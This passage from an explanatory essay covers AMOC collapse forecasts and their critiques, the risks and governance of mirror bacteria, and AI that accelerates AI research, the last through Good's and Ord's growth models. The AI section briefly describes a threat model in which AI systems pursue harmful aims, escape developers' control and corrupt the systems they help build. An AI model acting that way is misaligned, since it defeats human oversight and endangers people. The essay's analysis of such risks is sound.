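| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.14 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 2.3 | 0.42 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

By the last row the circulation has lost only 37% of its strength, but shocks take ten times as long to fade.

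The same mathematics can be used to estimate the tipping date. Near the tipping point, α² is proportional to the remaining distance in a, so if a changes steadily, α² falls linearly and reaches zero at the tipping date. Suppose α has halved over 75 years. Then α² is a quarter of its original value, three quarters of the distance is gone, and 25 years remain. But if α has actually fallen by 40%, 42 years remain, and if it has fallen by 60%, 14 remain. A modest error in measuring the recovery rate can therefore shift the estimated date by more than a decade.

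### A predicted date

The best-known prediction is by Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen of the University of Copenhagen, who estimated in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023) that the AMOC would collapse around the middle of this century.

Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so the Ditlevsens used an indirect measure, or fingerprint. They took monthly sea-surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in the subpolar gyre, a region of the North Atlantic that should be cooler when the circulation is weaker. They removed the seasonal cycle and subtracted twice the global average warming, because they estimated that this region warms about twice as fast as the global ocean. Variance and autocorrelation, measured over 50-year windows, had been above their earlier range since about 1970.

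The Ditlevsens assumed that the AMOC was approaching a fold and that the pressure on it had grown steadily since 1924, the starting year that fitted best. They first extended a straight line, as in the example above, which reached zero in 2057. They then found the version of the model that made the whole temperature record most probable, which put the collapse in 2065. To estimate the uncertainty, they simulated 1,000 records from the fitted model and dated the collapse in each. This gave a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109.

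That interval has changed twice. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave 2034 to 2128 in a preprint of April 2023, and 2025 to 2095 in the article published that July. The present dates come from their *Author Correction* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2025), which fixed an error in the computer code. The correction moved the earliest date from two years after the article's publication to fourteen, with no new data. The Ditlevsens warned that their interval assumes the model is approximately correct, and that the collapse might be only partial.

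### The case against the date

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the Ditlevsens' second method on artificial data from a system that cannot tip. The random shocks in this system became more persistent over time, as real weather disturbances might. The method still gave a collapse date every time. It performed better than two alternatives when the data came from exactly the kind of model it assumes, but nobody knows whether the AMOC fits that model.

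The temperature data are also a problem. There were few measurements in the 19th century, and the technique used to fill the gaps in the Ditlevsens' data set pulls the missing values towards the average. This makes the early decades look less variable than they were, so variance seems to rise as coverage improves. When Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the Ditlevsens' forecasting method to other data sets and other fingerprints of the circulation, the resulting dates ranged from this century to beyond the year 4700, and some runs produced no collapse.

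In *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*, Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the Ditlevsens' equation contains x² but no x³, so it always has a tipping point, whatever the data look like. They replaced it with a cubic equation, which can have either a tipping point or a smooth, reversible decline. The cubic equation fitted the temperature record at least as well, and its best fit was a smooth decline. When they simulated data from that fit, the Ditlevsens' method still predicted a collapse around mid-century. Several of these researchers had also worked on the 2024 study, so the two critiques are not independent.

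They also found that the Ditlevsens had skipped a step in averaging the temperatures and had included areas covered by sea ice. After they corrected these errors, the record's variance and autocorrelation were no longer unusually high by the Ditlevsens' own test.

The table shows how much the result depends on choices like these:

| Analysis | Estimated collapse |
|---|---|
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, corrected version | 2065 (95% interval 2037–2109) |
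| Same, but subtracting global warming once instead of twice | 2123 (2075–2288) |
| Morr and colleagues, without a penalty that steers the fit away from small values of one parameter | 95% interval 2042–2834, or 2042–5108 with improved code |
| Morr and colleagues, Bayesian version | 2122 (2055–2512) |
| Morr and colleagues, cubic equation | None |

Most of the extra uncertainty is toward later dates. The critics have shown that the data do not establish a collapse this century, but they acknowledge that they have not ruled one out. Ben-Yami and colleagues also distinguish the predicted date from the evidence that the circulation has become less stable. The recovery rate, which is less sensitive to gaps in the data than variance is, still declines significantly when they allow for those gaps.

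*Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) applied machine learning to temperature and salinity data and again predicted a collapse before mid-century. This only weakly confirms the earlier forecasts, because the method also extrapolates from past trends.

### Tipping without warning, and warnings without tipping

Critical slowing down precedes a collapse only if conditions change slowly and the system's current state disappears. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) describes two other ways a system can tip.

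In noise-induced tipping, a random shock pushes the system past the balance point while the strong state still exists. In the simple model, this takes a shock of 1.0 when a = 0 but only about 0.11 when a = −0.38. Recovery may have slowed by then, but the data cannot be used to predict when a large enough shock will arrive. The shock may also collapse only part of the circulation. *Transition Probabilities of Noise-induced Transitions of the Atlantic Ocean Circulation* (Castellana, Baars and colleagues, 2019) found that partial and full collapses have different probabilities.

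In rate-induced tipping, a system tips because conditions change too fast for it to adjust. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) tested this by raising carbon dioxide at different speeds in a climate model. When carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, the AMOC remained stable up to 5.5°C of global warming. The deep ocean had time to adjust along with the surface, while more evaporation and less sea ice counteracted the salt feedback. When carbon dioxide rose faster, the AMOC collapsed at about 2°C of warming. Atmospheric carbon dioxide has recently been rising roughly five times as fast as in the slow simulation.

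The usual warning signals work poorly for this kind of tipping. In a simplified model of the AMOC, *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) found that they tended to give false alarms in runs that never tipped. Lohmann adds that recovery can slow before a harmless change, or before a change to a state other than the one people fear. The subpolar gyre, for example, may have its own tipping point. The Ditlevsens use the gyre's temperatures as a fingerprint of the AMOC, so a warning in those temperatures might concern only the gyre.

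Even a real warning signal can take centuries to detect. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) found that a climate model gave up to 250 years of warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. The temperature record that the Ditlevsens used covers 150 years.

### What climate models show

Climate models calculate the currents from physics, so they do not have to assume a tipping point. The Ditlevsens note that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used such models to judge a full collapse this century unlikely. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) subjected 34 models to extreme greenhouse warming or large amounts of fresh water. The AMOC weakened but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing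 deep water up to the surface, and that water has to sink again somewhere.

*Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with up to 10°C of warming and a melting Greenland ice sheet. The circulation became weak enough to count as collapsed under a common definition, but it declined almost in proportion to the warming and recovered promptly when the model cooled. There was no hysteresis, so the decline did not involve a tipping point. Whether the AMOC "collapses" therefore depends partly on whether "collapse" means becoming very weak or being unable to recover easily.

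Other simulations do show tipping. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) made the AMOC collapse in a complex climate model by adding fresh water. They identified a minimum in the amount of fresh water the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary as a physical warning sign, and concluded from reconstructions of the real ocean that the AMOC is heading towards tipping. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) used a more detailed ocean simulation, in which the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites have recorded a gradual northward shift since 1993, but no such jump. A sign like this is easier to check than a statistical trend because it follows from a known mechanism. However,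 the jump comes from one simulation driven by fresh water, and global warming may weaken the circulation in a different way.

The models could all share a bias towards stability. In *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation*, Boers (2026) found no critical slowing down in the temperature fingerprint in any of 27 models' simulations of the years since 1850, although it appears in the observations. Boers argues that the observed signal probably comes from the AMOC, because no other process in the models produces it. But the models might leave out the process responsible, and flaws in the temperature record could account for part of the signal. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) found signs of lost stability in the eastern subpolar North Atlantic in both models and observations. The simulated signs matched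 the observed ones only when the models warmed beyond the Paris Agreement's goal, which suggests that the real circulation is less stable than the simulated one.

The models agree more on weakening than on collapse. According to ICCI's *AMOC May Weaken by Around 50% This Century with Even “Moderate” Emissions* (2026), projections adjusted to match ocean observations show the circulation losing 42 to 58% of its strength by 2100, compared with about 32% in the ordinary model average. Weakening on that scale would be serious even without a tipping point.

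### Asking experts

In expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for their own probabilities, which can draw on models, data and theory together. Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues published interviews with 12 leading climate scientists in 2007. For a world 4°C warmer by 2100, eight of them put the probability of having triggered an AMOC collapse clearly above zero, and three of those eight put it above 40%. Averaging these answers would hide the disagreement, which was the most informative result. Such judgements also go out of date. *Remotely sensing potential climate change tipping points across scales* notes that estimates of how one tipping point might trigger another still rely on a "dated expert elicitation".

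*Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2026 workshop of 61 specialists. They broadly agreed that the AMOC will weaken as the world warms, and that statistical warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. They disagreed about whether realistic warming could make the AMOC tip, and the workshop did not produce probabilities.

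Experts at the workshop disagreed most about whether the circulation has already weakened since about 1850. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf (2025), in *High-resolution ‘fingerprint’ images reveal a weakening Atlantic Ocean circulation (AMOC)*, thinks it is likely now at its weakest in at least a millennium. Others doubted that sea temperatures are a reliable guide to the circulation's strength, because winds, clouds and air pollution also affect them. Experts mostly read the same papers and use the same models, so even if they all agreed, their opinions would not be independent evidence.

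### The geological record

Ice and sediments preserve a record of abrupt climate changes during the last ice age, which many scientists attribute to switches between two states of the AMOC. This record is the closest thing to direct evidence that the real ocean can tip. The workshop's participants agreed that the strength and structure of the circulation almost certainly changed in those periods, but that the evidence for total collapses is weaker than scientists once thought.

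By contrast, Gerber, Lippold and colleagues (2025), in *Low variability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation throughout the Holocene*, found little change in the circulation during the Holocene, the warm period of the past 11,700 years. But the Holocene is a poor guide to the present, because carbon dioxide never rose nearly as fast as it does now.

Researchers have also tested warning signals on ancient transitions. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes an "excellent prediction", from Pacific sediments, of the shift to an icy climate about 34 million years ago. But researchers chose such cases because they already knew that a transition had followed. To find the rate of false alarms, they would also have to test long periods without a transition. The shells of long-lived clams and similar animals may show a false alarm. They record a loss of stability in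 the subpolar North Atlantic in the early 20th century, but the AMOC did not collapse afterwards.

### What can be known in advance

The physics of the salt feedback makes a threshold plausible, and some models have one, but the temperature at which it would be crossed is much less certain. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra cite a current estimate of 4°C of global warming, with a range of 1.4 to 8°C. That range runs from close to today's level to more than most projections for this century. Their own simulations suggest that the threshold depends on how fast the world warms, so no single temperature is right. Nobody can yet predict the date of a collapse, because that would require knowing the threshold, future emissions and the timing of random shocks.

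A government can decide whether to cut emissions without knowing the date of a collapse. Slower and smaller warming reduces the risk under every mechanism described here, just as making fewer CFCs protected the ozone layer before anyone had explained the ozone hole. A date would matter more for deciding when to prepare farms and cities for a colder Europe. Commenting on the Ditlevsens' paper, Rahmstorf called a collapse a risk that people should want to rule out with 99.9% certainty. No existing method can rule it out with anything near that certainty, so the value of cutting emissions faster depends partly on how much weight a cost-benefit analysis gives to unlikely but enormous damages.

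## Mirror bacteria

Nobody has ever made a mirror bacterium, and many biologists want to make sure that nobody does. They can't study one directly, the way oceanographers can measure the Atlantic circulation, so they have had to judge its dangers from what they know about molecules, immune systems and how ordinary bacteria live and die.

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be rotated to match the other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. Some small molecules, such as glycerol, are achiral, meaning they are identical to their mirror images.

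Every chiral molecule in a mirror bacterium would have the opposite handedness to its counterpart in a natural bacterium. By itself, a mirror bacterium would live and divide just as the natural one does. But enzymes, viruses and immune cells recognise molecules largely by their shape, so a mirror bacterium's molecules would fit badly with those of every other organism it met. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all these molecules at once.

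This mismatch once made mirror life look safe. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed in their book *Regenesis* that mirror organisms would neither affect other life nor catch its diseases. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that as late as 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a group that hoped to build mirror cells and "safely deploy" them. In December 2024, Church and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* against creating such organisms. According to *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), most of them had at first doubted the danger, and some had regarded mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. They came to think that other life could not stop a mirror bacterium if it could not harm one.

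Their article and a 299-page technical report argue that mirror bacteria could find enough food outside the laboratory, that immune systems would struggle to detect and kill them, and that few predators could eat them. They might therefore grow in many hosts and habitats. Scientists can examine each claim separately, even though mirror bacteria do not exist.

### Food outside the laboratory

Bacteria get nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur from achiral substances such as ammonium and phosphate, which a mirror bacterium could use equally well. Carbon would be harder for it to obtain, because much of the carbon in nature is in chiral molecules such as sugars. But many bacteria, including *E. coli*, grow well in laboratory broths that contain no chiral nutrients. A mirror *E. coli* should too. This is one of the safest inferences in the argument, because mirror-image molecules react with achiral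 ones exactly as their natural counterparts do.

It is harder to predict how well mirror bacteria would grow in soil or in a human body. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, cite evidence that *E. coli* can live on as little as 20 micrograms of a suitable carbon source per litre, and that soil, fresh water and animal tissues contain enough achiral nutrients. They expect mirror bacteria to grow more slowly than ordinary ones but not to starve, and to evolve a broader diet over time. (Vaughn Cooper signed the 2024 warning, and Jolien Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit organisation that promotes discussion of the risk, so their review is not an independent check.)

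Natural environments also contain dozens of substances that would be foreign to a mirror organism, and some might poison it. The limited research so far suggests that molecules of the opposite handedness harm bacteria only at concentrations far above those in nature, but Cooper and Sweere want more work on this.

At a workshop in Washington in September 2025 (summarised in the US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology*, 2026), critics raised the broader concern that comparing mirror bacteria to successful invasive species may make the bacteria look hardier than they would be. Biologists know what can live in the wild mainly from organisms that succeeded there, but the fossil record contains many that failed.

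### Weakened immune defences

The immune system detects bacteria by binding to molecules typical of them. Immune cells then engulf the bacteria, cut up their proteins and display the fragments to other cells, which help to organise the production of antibodies. All these steps depend on molecular shape. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which isolated mirror proteins resisted being cut up and did not reliably trigger antibodies. From these results, they infer that a whole mirror bacterium would also escape much of the immune response.

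Cooper and Sweere use inherited immune disorders to suggest what an infection with mirror bacteria might be like. One disorder disables many of the receptors that detect bacteria, and another prevents cells from displaying protein fragments. Both cause severe infections from early life, and at least 40% of patients die despite aggressive treatment. A mirror bacterium would probably impair more of the immune system than either disorder does, although the comparison is imperfect.

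Some immune defences do not depend on handedness. Certain immune cells engulf even latex beads and asbestos fibres, and attack what they engulf with reactive forms of oxygen, to which mirror bacteria would still be vulnerable. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, point to the anthrax bacterium, whose outer coat consists of a right-handed amino acid. A vaccine made from this material produced antibodies against the coat, so the immune system can recognise some mirror molecules. However, the immune system probably cannot produce antibody responses to mirror bacteria that require protein fragments, and Imperiale and Casadevall think it would be unwise to rely only on responses that do not require them.

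The biochemist Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks calls to restrict the research are premature. Zhu (2025) notes that glycans, the complex sugars that help immune systems tell the body's own cells from foreign ones, vary more in handedness than proteins do. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror proteins.

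The combined effect of the surviving defences depends largely on whether they operate independently. If they do, they could partly compensate for the defences that fail. If one defence needs a signal from another to start, a single failure could disable both. Nobody can yet predict the combined effect with confidence.

The mismatch would also make mirror bacteria less able to attack a host. Ordinary pathogens cling to tissue and invade cells with molecules that fit those of their hosts, and the mirror versions would not fit. The UK Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), which records a meeting of experts that January, concludes that nobody knows how this loss would balance against immune evasion. The warning counters that bacteria regularly enter the body through small injuries and the slightly leaky lining of the gut. Once inside, a bacterium that kept dividing could kill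 by numbers alone, without toxins or special means of invasion. This answer is reasonable if the evidence shows that mirror bacteria could find enough food in the body to keep dividing.

### Few natural enemies

The evidence that mirror bacteria would have fewer enemies is strongest for phages, the viruses that kill more bacteria than anything else does. A phage relies on the bacterium it infects to make proteins from its genes, which a mirror bacterium could not do. Only a mirror phage could infect a mirror bacterium, and one is very unlikely to evolve from ordinary phages.

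The case is weaker for the single-celled animals and other grazers that eat bacteria. They would probably have trouble finding mirror bacteria and could not digest their large molecules. They might evolve ways to use mirror bacteria as food, but they would face little pressure to do so until mirror bacteria were already common. Many of the toxins that bacteria use against each other would probably fail against mirror bacteria too.

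When researchers put short pieces of DNA in pond water, the ordinary form lasted only a day, but the mirror form was still detectable a year later. This is good evidence that enzymes do not break down mirror DNA. It does not show that a living mirror cell would last as long, because drying, heat and starvation kill cells of either handedness.

### Births against deaths

Whether mirror bacteria would spread depends on their reproduction number. Suppose that ordinary bacteria in a pond have equal birth and death rates, so their numbers are steady. A mirror version would divide at only a fraction g of the ordinary rate, because it had less food, and die at only a fraction m, because it had fewer enemies. Over a mirror bacterium's lifetime, its reproduction number would then be

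R = g / m

The values below are invented, but they show how sensitive the result is:

| Growth rate, compared with ordinary bacteria (g) | Death rate, compared with ordinary bacteria (m) | Reproduction number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2 | Spreads |
| 20% | 30% | 0.67 | Dies out |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5 | Dies out |
| 50% | 30% | 1.67 | Spreads |

Whether mirror bacteria would spread depends on which falls further below that of ordinary bacteria, their growth rate or their death rate. Slow growth alone therefore doesn't show that they would die out, and a lack of predators alone doesn't show that they would spread. The warning gives good reasons to expect both rates to be well below those of ordinary bacteria, but nobody has measured either.

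In the table's first row, ordinary bacteria divide and die at a rate of once a day, and the mirror population grows by about 10% a day, doubling in about a week. Its reproduction number would fall as it used up the achiral food, so growth would level off. As with self-replicating nanomachines, this limit might not come early enough to prevent serious harm. Even a sparse population in soil and water could keep infecting people, animals and crops, without the infection having to pass directly from person to person.

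Most accidental releases might fail, as most introductions of ordinary organisms to new places do. But a population that established itself would be almost impossible to remove, so the risk would accumulate with each release. If each release had a 1% chance of taking hold, 100 releases would have a 63% chance of producing at least one lasting population.

Multiplying the probabilities of the links in the argument gives the overall risk only if each probability assumes that the earlier links hold, and only if the catastrophe requires every link. Four links at 50% each would give about 6%, and four at 80% would give 41%. The catastrophe may not require every link, since mirror bacteria could damage ecosystems without infecting people. The links also depend on a shared factor, which is how well enzymes digest mirror molecules. If enzymes did this better than expected, both immune cells and predators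 might cope better with the bacteria.

Adamala and colleagues write that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They give no probability, and their claim is much weaker than saying that such a disaster is likely. Michael Kay, a biochemist who signed the warning, said there was not enough information for a definitive estimate, according to IFLScience. The Stanford law professor Hank Greely doubts that mirror bacteria would end all life on Earth, because biology usually turns out to be more complicated than people expect, but in CISAC's *Health Policy Forum* he still supports a moratorium on creating them.

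### Containment and treatment

Engineering mirror bacteria to depend on several nutrients that do not exist in nature would make an accidental escape less dangerous, according to the warning, but someone could later remove those dependencies or make bacteria without them. High-security laboratories also have accidents. One study that Cooper and Sweere cited found about 70 cases between 1975 and 2016 in which human actions exposed people to dangerous pathogens, most of them by accident. Rare escapes of an ordinary pathogen are easier to tolerate than an escape that nobody could reverse.

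Doctors would have some treatments. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* found in computer models that antibiotics bind less well to mirror versions of their targets. Cooper and Sweere still expect two existing classes of antibiotics, fluoroquinolones and sulphonamides, to work, because they depend less on molecular handedness. But antibiotics normally work together with the patient's immune system, which might contribute little against mirror bacteria.

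Nobody could treat whole ecosystems with antibiotics. Releasing mirror phages could reduce the number of mirror bacteria, but according to the technical report, which Hanks quotes, there is "little realistic prospect" of averting the main harm this way. Phages that infect only mirror bacteria would die back as those bacteria became scarce, before eliminating them.

### A distant danger and a useful chemistry

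Zhu argues that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. Zhu's laboratory took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and the simplest bacterium contains hundreds or thousands of different components. Nobody has yet assembled even an ordinary living cell from its parts.

The scientists who issued the warning mostly agree that mirror bacteria would be difficult to make. Two of them, writing in Think Global Health, put mirror bacteria 10 to 30 years away, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimated cost of about half a billion dollars. Participants at the British meeting thought that mirror organisms were at least decades away, but did not rule out a sudden breakthrough. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a distant danger justifies restrictions now. Zhu compares such restrictions to banning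 molecular cloning long before it produced insulin for medical use. Supporters of restrictions can answer, as Collingridge argued, that a technology is easiest to stop before companies and careers depend on it.

Restrictions would do the most harm if they covered mirror molecules as well as mirror organisms. The body's enzymes break down mirror molecules slowly, so mirror drugs can last longer, and they usually provoke a milder immune response. Researchers are developing dozens of mirror molecules as possible treatments for cancer, infections and other diseases. Adamala and colleagues recommend no new restrictions on this research unless it aims to create a mirror bacterium.

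Mirror bacteria could manufacture such drugs, and the Government Office for Science describes this as a key motive for making the bacteria. Imperiale and Casadevall apply a test they first designed for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. They ask whether the research addresses a problem that people must solve to protect humanity from a significant threat, whether suitable experts have weighed its benefits and risks, and whether researchers can minimise those risks. Most mirror molecules largely pass this test, but mirror organisms fail because chemists can look for other ways to make the molecules, and because producing drugs in large quantities in a laboratory of the highest security level would be impractical.

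### Where to stop

By 2026 there was broad agreement that nobody should make a mirror organism for now. Participants at the anniversary conference at Asilomar in February 2025 said no one should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several American funders said they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, whereas Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its list of subjects that could be misused. The Institut Pasteur held a conference in Paris in 2025. The series continued in Manchester, and another meeting was planned for Singapore in autumn 2026.

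These statements did not impose a binding ban. In February 2026 Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not declared an immediate moratorium. Fady thought that a ban on research aimed directly at creating mirror life should be uncontroversial. It is harder to decide how much of the research leading up to it should also stop.

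Adamala and colleagues want to block a few key precursors, including a complete mirror genome. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the Washington workshop, suggested that the limit might have to be set at a mirror ribosome, which would make mirror proteins. That limit would stop work that Zhu's laboratory has pursued since 2016 and that Zhu expects to speed up drug discovery greatly. Fady would prefer that nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept one if researchers agreed never to put it into a cell.

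Zhu argues that a mirror cell would take much longer to build than an ordinary self-replicating cell, and would consider restrictions only once someone has assembled the ordinary one. This would preserve the most research, but it depends on governments agreeing on rules before anyone builds the mirror version. At the other extreme, the National Academies workshop considered a stopping point that would prohibit building even an ordinary ribosome from scratch, which would limit what researchers could learn about how all cells make proteins.

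*Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, proposes several points at which scientists would stop and reassess the evidence, instead of a single ban. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a reply in the same magazine, objects that this procedure suits legitimate researchers but takes too little account of people who want to cause a catastrophe. Such people would not stop to reassess, and they could use whatever legitimate researchers had published.

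The evidence needed to justify a restriction depends on what it bans. A plausible argument that mirror bacteria could cause a catastrophe is enough to justify banning them, since the useful molecules can be made in other ways and little would be lost. Banning mirror ribosomes would delay medical research, so it would require better evidence that mirror bacteria could spread.

### Experiments without the organism

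Researchers can gather some of that evidence without making anything dangerous, because chirality is symmetrical. An ordinary bacterium surrounded by mirror nutrients has the same difficulty as a mirror bacterium surrounded by ordinary ones. Cooper and Sweere therefore suggest testing how well ordinary bacteria grow and adapt on mirror nutrients. The same symmetry could help in testing drugs. If the mirror image of an antibiotic fails to kill ordinary bacteria, the ordinary antibiotic should fail against mirror versions of those bacteria.

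Immunologists can expose human cells, miniature lab-grown organs or animals to isolated mirror molecules, as participants in the Washington workshop proposed. Fady considers this the most important next step, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has listed low-risk experiments. Ecologists could also measure what share of bacterial deaths comes from phages, grazers and other causes, and which of those causes depend on handedness. These measurements would narrow the range for m in the formula above.

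Researchers could also look for mirror microbes in nature. Biologists cannot grow an estimated 99% of microbes with current methods, and Imperiale and Casadevall raise the possibility that a few of these might be mirror life, though they have no evidence that any are. If someone found such microbes, their long coexistence with ordinary life would serve as a natural experiment, and would suggest that at least some kinds of mirror organism are less dangerous than people fear. Existing methods of monitoring for biological threats recognise only natural chirality, so they would miss mirror microbes. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, published in October 2026, proposes a test that uses light instead.

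None of these experiments would test the whole chain at once. In the 1970s, biologists could test the worst case for recombinant DNA with a mouse virus that was not known to infect people. Mirror bacteria have no similarly harmless substitute, because any mirror organism that could be used to test survival in the wild could itself be the hazard.

The growth experiments could be the most informative, because every feared outcome requires the bacteria to multiply outside the laboratory. A strong immune response to mirror molecules would make human disease less likely but leave the danger to ecosystems. Very poor growth on realistic mixtures of nutrients would weaken the case for both dangers, although it would not rule out growth by strains engineered to use more nutrients. Adamala and colleagues say that compelling evidence of safety would change their recommendation, but they do not specify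 in their *Science* article which results would count. Agreeing on the criteria before the experiments begin would help avoid the slow revision of rules that followed Asilomar.

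## AI that speeds up AI research

Unlike mirror bacteria, AI that speeds up AI research already exists, so people can measure the process as it happens. Companies use AI systems to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next generation of AI systems. People disagree about whether this help makes progress somewhat faster or makes it keep accelerating, and whether humans could still control the result.

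### Good's argument and the feared harm

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the main argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

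Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the argument relies on repetition. The first machine designs a second, which designs a third, and each is better at design than the one before. Ord calls this process recursive self-improvement, even when people still do most of the work.

Ord gives several reasons why the process might be extremely dangerous. It would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, such as safety research and society's efforts to understand and respond. Each new model would be a bigger jump from the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. One AI system with harmful aims could corrupt every system it helped to build. A company a few months ahead of its rivals might also gain a decisive lead.

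Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, urged the AI industry on 12 September 2026 to "slow the pace" of improvement so that safety measures could catch up, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

For faster AI research to lead to catastrophe, the acceleration would have to last long enough to produce systems far more capable than today's. Those systems would have to be good at research and at activities that give power over people, such as hacking or persuasion. Some would have to pursue harmful aims, either because their developers had lost control of them or because someone had told them to. The people responsible for safety would also have to fail to notice or stop this in time. A forecaster estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe has to judge all of these conditions as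 well as the speed of progress. The conditions are linked, because faster progress leaves less time to find out what a system will do.

### Growth that is faster than exponential

Ord begins with an equation that many recent models use:

dA/dt = k · A^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is the capability of AI systems, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how strongly greater capability speeds up further progress. If r is 0, capability rises by the same amount every year. If r is between 0 and 1, the yearly gains get larger but the percentage growth rate falls. Growth is exponential if r is 1 and faster than exponential if r is greater than 1.

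In the table below, capability always starts at 1 and k is 0.5, so it initially grows at a rate of 50% a year:

| r | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 3.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 7.03 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4 | 16 | 1,600 |

After a year, someone with imperfect measurements could hardly tell these processes apart. When r is 1.5, the first doubling takes 14 months, the next 10, then 7, then 5. The doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into four years, so the equation gives infinite capability at the end of the fourth year, which mathematicians call a singularity.

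Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real machine to become infinitely capable. Some factor that the equation leaves out would slow growth first, as the ceiling does in logistic growth. But capability could still increase greatly before then. In the table, it rises a hundredfold in the last 0.9 years.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A, where A is capability. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, it reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it remains finite at every date.

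Both equations treat improvement as continuous, although developers have to finish one generation of AI before it can help to build the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Suppose that the first generation takes a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on. Infinitely many generations would then fit into two years, so the total improvement would be infinite even if each generation improved by the same fixed amount.

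If every generation takes at least three months, at most eight fit into two years. If capability started at 2 and squared itself in every generation, it would then reach about 10⁷⁷, which is enormous but finite. Capability can therefore become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. It must also shrink fast enough to keep the total time finite, because generations lasting a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on would take an unlimited time in total.

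Ord expects that if faster-than-exponential growth ever starts, it will end when developers can no longer shorten the time between AI generations. This makes the most extreme outcome less likely, but a government that needs a year to pass a law could still fall behind, because four three-month generations would go by in that year.

### Two meanings of r

Researchers in this field use the letter r for two different quantities. Ord shows how his exponent relates to a standard economic model of research, which has two parameters. One, λ, measures how much adding researchers speeds up discovery, and is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The other, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do the research on a fixed number of chips, and A is how efficiently they use those chips, then Ord's exponent is

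r = 1 + λ − β

Other researchers use r for returns to research effort, which equals λ/β. This is how many times efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, Ord's exponent is 1.25 and r is 2. Both exceed 1 whenever λ is greater than β, so either one shows whether growth accelerates. But using a published estimate of one in a formula that needs the other would give the wrong speed.

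### A reproduction number for AI research

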